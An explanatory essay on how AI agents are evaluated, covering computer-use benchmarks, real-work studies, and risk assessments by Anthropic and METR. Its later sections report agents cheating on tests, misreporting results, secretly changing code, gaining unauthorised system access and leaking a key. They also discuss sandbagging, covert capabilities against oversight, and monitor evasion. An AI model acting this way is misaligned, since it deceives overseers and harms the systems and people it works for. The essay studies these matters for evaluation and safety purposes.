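GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, though the two completed similar numbers of tasks when Opus 4.7 took one action per turn. MiniMax M3 switched between the two approaches more than the other models did, without settling on either, and scored zero on 45%. Each model was run only once, and these differences may reflect the models' general ability more than their methods.

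One argument for accepting scripts is that users usually want a correct spreadsheet and don't care how it was made. A test that banned scripts would also penalise agents for working efficiently. Scripts are often cheaper, as the office tasks showed, and *CUA-Universe* (Wang, 2026) argues that real computer work combines looking at the screen with fast, precise commands. A small model trained to mix the two gained 16.8 points on OSWorld and needed 57% fewer steps.

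Steelman Labs disagrees, arguing that agents avoid the interface and use huge amounts of computation to work around clicks, so their scores don't carry over to messy real software. It calls the present approach of larger models and more tokens a dead end. This criticism is strongest where no shortcut exists, such as on a locked-down company computer or in an old program that stores its data in an unreadable format.

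A script can also produce something that only resembles what the user asked for. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. When another task called for a Morph transition in a presentation, GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames, which a user couldn't adjust like a real transition. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible programs but also failed both tasks. It kept the workbook's structure intact but missed one approval, and it built the transition from approximate picture objects.

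A script is therefore a legitimate way to do the task if the finished file has all the properties the user needs, including being editable. If the file lacks any of them, the checker should fail it for that reason and not because the agent used a script. To do this, the checker has to inspect the file's structure as well as its appearance.

These results do partly test agents' skill with the interface. Agents couldn't have reached 86% on OSWorld with scripts alone, and the agents that scored 98% on office tasks could access the files only through the screen. But those office tasks used Microsoft's web programs, which are among the most familiar software in the world. Agents still do much worse on tasks with moving windows, drawn lines or precise 3D geometry, and in September 2026 *OSWorld-Pro* still found click mistakes among the characteristic failures of some models.

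A tester can measure how much an agent's score on a particular program depends on running code by repeating the same tasks with and without code, as Artificial Analysis did. The score with code is the relevant one for a company whose agents can run it. A company that depends on software that can only be operated through its screen interface needs the score without code, which nobody has published for most specialist programs.

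## Whether test success predicts success at real work

An agent can pass 85% of a benchmark's tasks and still be of little use in an office. Using the score to predict success at real work assumes that the tasks resemble the work, that the agent will have as much information at work as it did in the test, and that the checker accepts what an employer would accept. Several groups have tried to measure success at real work more directly by giving agents paid or in-house work and having people judge the results.

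### Where the inference can fail

Most jobs mix several kinds of work. If a share *p_k* of the job's tasks is of kind *k*, and the agent succeeds at that kind with probability *s_k*, it completes

Σ *p_k s_k*

of the tasks. A benchmark estimates the same sum with its own mixture, which may be quite different from the job's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives two such rates from inside OpenAI. Agents succeeded without human intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a job were four fifths monitoring and one fifth coding of this kind, the agents would complete about 68% of it. With the proportions reversed, they would complete about 36%.

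Benchmark designers don't choose their mix of tasks at random. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate tasks against earlier AI models instead of people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

Even when a test has the right mixture of tasks, an agent may do worse at work because it lacks context. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to agents and to the people it times. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a particular code base. For example, an agent has to find out or be told that a client hates bar charts, which an employee may already know.

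Real work also tends to have vaguer standards of success. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and its original time-horizon study found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Real work also involves other people, who have to be consulted and persuaded, and who change their minds. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

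How useful a given success rate is also depends on the consequences of errors. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and checking an agent's version takes 20 minutes. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 80 minutes. If instead nobody can check the result and each failure takes ten hours to fix, the agent must succeed more than 80% of the time to save any time.

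### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

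The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

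The 95% interval for the 41.3%, based on 240 projects, is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the rise from 2.5%. Better harnesses may explain some of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex with an added tool for controlling the screen. It gave them a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Most projects had a budget of $50, or $150 with Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

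Desktop benchmarks put the three July models in the same order but poorly predicted how often the models would satisfy a client. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by less than two points on OSWorld, yet it completed nearly twice as many freelance projects. OSWorld scores are already close to the maximum, so even a large improvement can raise a model's score by only a few points.

The time a project had taken the professional was also a poor guide to whether agents would succeed. They did no worse on longer projects, and if anything did slightly better. Agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating a time horizon.

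Many of the deliverables look better than they are. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a close look at the prongs holding the stone showed that it wasn't professional work.

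This also makes it hard to automate the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions in the relevant programs, and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

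The judge still ranked models much as people did (rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help track relative progress. But it made the new models look two to three times as successful as they were. To judge a 3D model properly, the judge has to operate 3D software, which is one of the skills the agents lack.

Even with human judges, the index covers only part of freelance work. The agent works from a written brief, so the score doesn't show how it would handle a client who rejects a draft and asks for something different. Each project also counts equally, whatever the client paid. Despite these limits, the index is probably the best available test of whether test success predicts success at real work, because clients paid for the projects and the agent's work is judged against what a professional delivered.

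### Meeting an employer's standard

Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own work. In an early attempt, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed them all. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. The organisation has since built the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of 11 tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI scores their output on a rubric, a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work.

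In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65% of the rubric. Hong and colleagues say such a score still means the task was failed, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also be meeting the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

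When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A checker that looked for a completed experiment and a written conclusion might have passed the work, but a colleague who relied on it would have been misled.

The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required them to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer produced a simple one.

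A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

With 11 tasks from a single research organisation, these results can't give a reliable success rate for office work. Changes to the set also keep it difficult. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks helps show what AI can't yet do, but the average then understates how much of Epoch AI's work the models can handle. It could stay below 100% for years even as staff hand over more tasks to AI.

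In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, scoring its solutions both with human-written tests and by reviewing the code as a whole. The tests passed 38% of the solutions, but the review found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. The code often worked as intended, but it lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or fell short of the projects' formatting and quality standards. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

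With zero out of 18 accepted, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 15%. The model is also very old now, so the size of the gap may have changed a lot. The study is useful mainly because both kinds of scoring were applied to the same agent, tasks and code, so the difference must come from what each one counts as success. It also shows that work that fails an employer's standard can still be useful, because an agent that does two thirds of the work saves time as long as somebody checks it.

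Programs can't score some kinds of work, and METR included a few such tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

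The same article reports that METR considers newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the two statements cover different models. Either way, models have improved at this work, but the rate is much harder to judge because a few verbal grades from METR's own staff don't measure the size of the improvement.

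### What happens when people use agents

Employers and researchers still choose the tasks in these studies, whereas in everyday use people ask for whatever they need. In a three-week study, eight blind computer users gave an agent 1,258 commands, and the success rate for GPT-5 was 52.5%.

This is fairly close to the 57.6% that GPT-5 averaged on OSWorld in the Agent S3 harness, which suggests the benchmark score was roughly accurate. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since the harnesses and requests differed. With only eight people, one person's habits could also shift the result by several points. But the same success rate may be less useful to a blind user. A sighted person can often see at a glance that the agent has edited the wrong file, whereas someone using a screen reader may need several steps to find out.

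Far more data comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Staff delegated longer and more complex tasks than before, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. Attendance fell at some teams' sessions for helping researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

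OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

In the same document, OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the intervention figures, because the definition allows for human help. It doesn't mean that the agent can complete three days' work unattended.

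The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers work that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes reports these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some tasks that didn't count as unaided successes may have succeeded with help, so they weren't necessarily failures. The technology site TechRadar overlooks this when its summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, turns the 25% success rate for inference code into a claim that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks.

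The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. The table understates the improvement if they trusted agents with harder work in October than in March, and overstates it if they had learned to give agents only suitable work. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite the failures. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. Staff at a company that sells coding agents may overrate them somewhat, but they would be unlikely to value them this highly if the agents only created extra work.

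### Do the internal figures contradict the benchmarks?

Naam argues that they do. His comparison uses the 80% time horizon. He takes OpenAI's horizon from its November report and Google's from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. For the benchmark side, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into a horizon on METR's scale.

The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google come from converting the scores of the models the companies used. Naam also makes a less favourable comparison, using his estimate that the best model in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, gives horizons more than 110 times as long as the companies' own.

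His conversion seems reasonable. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 gives a converted horizon of 6.6 hours. Secondary reports of METR's November results put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long, so these models' 80% horizon would be about eight hours. The gap is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the index he used.

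The published success rates allow a rough check of the internal side. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's logistic curve through them:

1. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one. The groups are one doubling apart, so each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by 0.46.
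2. The 50% horizon is 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2 hours 13 minutes.
3. The 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is another three doublings down, at about 16 minutes.
4. The same steps for March give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

The 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam bases his claim of slow growth on the 80% horizon between June and October. My simple curve can't settle whether he is right, because it has only two points for each month and the 80% horizon lies far outside them.

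An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that are impossible or that the researcher abandons halfway. If 15% of tasks fail for these reasons, regardless of length, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Critics have raised impossible tasks as an objection to Naam's argument. METR looks for such tasks and repairs or removes them, but nobody does that for a researcher's requests.

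METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. METR's hours are those of a skilled person new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe someone who already knows it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so at that ratio a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone who knows the project two to eight. The internal 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is at the bottom of this range. If OpenAI's estimates do assume familiarity with the project, that could account for most of the gap, although the 5-to-18 ratio comes from only a few jobs.

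Ratios of hours can also exaggerate the gap. If OpenAI's work had the same flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's suite, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would need only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes. The remaining gap to 6.6 hours would then be a factor of 13 instead of 33. The possible error in METR's human times that ErnestScribbler examined could widen or narrow the gap.

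Two other differences could inflate the internal success rates and hide part of the gap. OpenAI's classifier may accept poor work, as the AI judge did on the Remote Labor Index, and researchers probably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail.

The internal data therefore shows that a benchmark horizon of a week is a bad estimate of how much of an experienced researcher's week an agent can take over. METR has told its readers the same, and the data doesn't show that its measurements are wrong. Naam's argument works well against forecasts that treat the benchmark horizon as the amount of real work an agent can take over. His argument that real progress is much slower is weaker, because it depends heavily on the chosen success rate and on which tasks researchers delegated.

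### Steady growth or a widening gap

People who extrapolate from benchmarks can accept that agents do worse at real work and still expect their performance there to follow the same trend, as the time horizons that METR measured in other fields have done. Even Cotra, who considers METR's time-based scale the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, soon found her forecast for 2026 too low.

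The Remote Labor Index supports this view. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The rate could easily have stayed near zero while coding scores rose, because the index's projects are varied, people judge the results, and project length doesn't predict failure.

A more ambitious version of the argument is about the pace of AI research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She writes that if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though she didn't work on it or see the full version.

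That evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also concerns what people and agents achieve together. Research could go twice as fast even if the agents constantly needed correcting, so a firm finding of acceleration wouldn't show that agents can do the work alone.

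Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work. The way models are trained is a plausible cause. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as with choosing a new research direction.

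Epoch AI's results and METR's judgement tasks both fit this explanation, and they are strong evidence of a gap. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. To find out, researchers would need to give successive models the same open-ended tasks for several years and have people judge the results by the same standard. The Remote Labor Index comes closest, and its scores have risen fast. But its projects have a brief and a finished product, so a defender of the "chasm" could fairly say they aren't open-ended enough. METR's evaluation-design task is a better example of open-ended work, and models have improved at that too. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

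Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A better test score can't refute this. Epoch AI handed part of its chart-making to a model once the model could do it reliably, but Epoch is a small organisation whose work is studying AI. A hospital or a bank would first have to decide who checks the agent's work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

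## What the tests can tell about risk

Evaluators who study catastrophic risk use autonomy tests to find out whether an agent is still too weak to do serious harm on its own. Usually, the developer first names a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. After tests meant to show whether the model is below that threshold, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it or protect it better.

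Test results are hard to compare with risk thresholds because the thresholds usually describe effects on the world, such as faster research or a successful attack, while tests measure performance on tasks.

### From a score to a decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for models that automate AI research, because research could speed up so much that people lose control of AI or one group gains far more power than everyone else. The threshold is double the pace of research from before AI helped much, and Cotra thinks the company has probably already crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the policy to the models the company had by 15 July, including "Model 2", which it used only internally.

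One piece of evidence is a test of whether a model could substitute for a researcher. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. These scores can't be converted directly into a research speedup. Suppose an agent instantly does 60% of a researcher's work. The other 40% takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If checking the agent's share takes a third as long as the researcher would have taken to do it, the total time is 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 of the original, and research goes only 1.7 times as fast. The same score could therefore correspond to a speedup above or below the threshold.

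Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. According to a news item on the investor site Webull, the company rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models didn't meet the threshold for additional safeguards. It was less confident than in earlier reports because its models had begun to score near the maximum on its most concrete task-based tests.

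METR's reviews over the year show that this argument relies less and less on task tests. For the February report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, among other evidence, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields.

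By June, tests could no longer set an upper limit on every model's ability. METR (2026) tried to find one quickly for Mythos 5, using 38 of its hardest software tasks, and couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task, and partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic.

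In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying investigation, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published document about the model's testing.

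The interval runs from 1.3 to 3, so progress may or may not have doubled. The comparison period also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, because AI may already have been helping researchers in 2024 and 2025. If it was, the speedup over unaided research would be larger.

METR can say without contradiction that the models may have crossed the threshold and that the risk was low, because an early warning is supposed to come before a catastrophe is possible. The warning is useful only if the developer acts on it. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a rigid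 rule tied to a poor measurement could stop harmless work or allow dangerous work. But the change also makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company would do if a test showed that a line had been crossed.

### What a pass or a fail shows

A pass is strong evidence that an agent has an ability, unless the agent cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's tests. But a pass shows the ability only with the test's particular tools, budget and defences. An agent that can break into a practice network might fail against a real one with security staff watching.

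A fail is harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If the model has the ability, their prompts, tools and budget would bring it out with probability *e*. After a fail, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*)

With good elicitation (*e* = 0.9), this probability is 9%. It rises to 33% at *e* = 0.5 and to 44% at *e* = 0.2, where the test has barely changed the estimate. Evaluators rarely know *e*. They can raise it by giving the agent more attempts and a better harness, but a model that fails on purpose would lower it without their knowledge.

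The kind of harm also affects how much reassurance a model's failure gives. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report argued that evidence about Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance about harms that require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harms that could result from a single action.

An agent might succeed at a harmful action on only 1% of its attempts, but keep trying until it succeeds or someone notices a failed attempt. If people notice 5% of the failures, its chance of succeeding first is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. If they notice half, its chance is about 2%. A 1% success rate is therefore reassuring only if people are likely to notice the agent's failures, which a capability test doesn't measure.

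Neither result shows what the model is inclined to do, so researchers study that separately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested leading models as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes situations. They describe cases in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a simulation is also weak evidence if the model recognised that it was in one.

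Some of the evidence now comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

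Anthropic blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The conditions were unusual, so the incidents don't show how often this would happen in normal use. They do show that these models could carry out some harmful actions outside a simulation, and did so without anyone asking them to attack those systems.

### Early tests of dangerous autonomy

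Two earlier projects tried to detect dangerous abilities before a model could use them from start to finish. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. Self-proliferation resembles the replication and adaptation that Kinniment and colleagues had studied a year earlier. DeepMind found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

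When an agent fails every attempt at a long task, its success rate shows little about how close it is to succeeding, so the researchers used two finer measures. For one, they divided a task into milestones and estimated the agent's chance of reaching each from the one before. An agent with a 40% chance at each of five milestones would finish the whole task about 1% of the time (0.4^5). Evaluators would need around a hundred complete runs to see one success, but far fewer to estimate a 40% chance at each stage.

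This estimate is too low if the agent can finish by a route that skips a milestone. It can be too high if testers start each stage from a clean state, because the agent never deals with its own earlier mistakes.

The other measure was how much expert help the agent needed. At a difficult step, the model proposed several actions and a human expert picked the best one. Picking one of eight options supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so four such choices supply 12 bits. An agent that picked at random from its own proposals would match all four choices in one of every 2^12 = 4,096 runs on average. Its chance of success could be much higher, since other choices might also work. The measure still helps compare models, because a model that needs 12 bits of help is closer to working alone than one that needs 40.

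The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the components of self-replication separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), running it on other computers and keeping it running there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions, when one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly.

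Like other component tests, RepliBench was more useful for finding which parts of the job stopped an agent than for estimating its chance of doing the whole job. Failing one component also didn't rule out the risk, because a person could help the agent past that step.

Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the old scores are poor evidence about current agents. The methods could still be used with harder tasks. Evaluators have also moved toward assessing how companies use their agents in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run outside the developer's control. Access matters a lot in such assessments because an agent with broad permissions and little supervision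 can do more damage than a stronger one with narrower permissions and closer supervision.

### Finished but unsafe

An AI agent can cause harm while using ordinary abilities to pursue a harmless goal. *OSWorld 2.0* comes with safety reports that examine how agents handle sensitive parts of ordinary work, separately from whether they complete it. In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 uploaded a secret key to GitLab during a run that earned full marks. In real work, anyone who could read the project could then have used the key.

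The safety findings also include an agent that used up all the disk space. This can stop other programs from saving data, and the damage may show up only after the agent has delivered a correct file.

These failures come from carelessness, and a higher completion rate could make them more common because agents would get far enough to upload, send or install things. For example, an agent that never finishes the GitLab project doesn't leak the key.

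Reporting safety violations separately from task completion is more informative than counting any violation as a failed task. If violations counted as failures, an agent that completes 40% of its tasks but causes damage in a quarter of those would score 30%, the same as an agent that completes 30% and causes no damage. An employer would probably prefer the second agent. Even so, avoiding a few planted hazards can't show that an agent is safe with everything else on the computer.

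### When weakness is the main protection

Anthropic's August report also covers *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer and users don't want. The company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

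The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

The trouble with relying on limited capabilities is that they don't stay limited. In simplified form, the chance of a catastrophe through some route is

*P*(tries) × *P*(able, if it tries) × *P*(nobody stops it, if it is able)

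With made-up values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5, the three factors multiply to 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If a later model is able half the time, the 0.01 becomes 0.5 and, if nothing else changes, the chance rises to one in 40. To get back to one in 2,000, the developer would have to show that the product of the other two factors is 50 times smaller than before, so evidence that was good enough for the old model may fall far short for the new one.

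The factors also depend on each other. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Several later claims rely on staff and monitoring systems not having seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't hide it. A more capable model could therefore weaken the evidence for all three factors at once. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its case, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and more awareness of being tested.

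The usual reply is that developers can rely on other evidence as models get stronger. They can restrict what agents can reach, monitor them, test how they are inclined to behave and learn from experience with earlier models. This is reasonable in principle, because people work safely with colleagues who could do great damage. Employers, for example, hire accountants without proof that they are incapable of theft.

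In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is good evidence against harmful behaviour that occurs often, but poor evidence about behaviour that occurs only when the stakes are high. A model such as Model 2, which Anthropic kept in-house, has no public record.

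Monitoring is a better candidate because evaluators can measure it. METR has built a prototype test of whether monitors catch agents doing side tasks and whether the agents can evade them. The share of side tasks caught is direct evidence about the third factor in the formula. But agents in such a test are following the tester's instructions. A stronger model might also hide its work better, so evaluators would have to repeat the test with every major release.

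METR's October review suggests that this other evidence isn't yet strong enough to replace evidence of limited capabilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that this is partly because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and because outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that scientists can judge it and other companies can copy what works.

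Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this evidence. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the November assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which could itself increase risk. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most. Companies have less reason to withhold evidence about safeguards, such as how often a monitor misses planted misbehaviour, because publishing a miss rate would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model.
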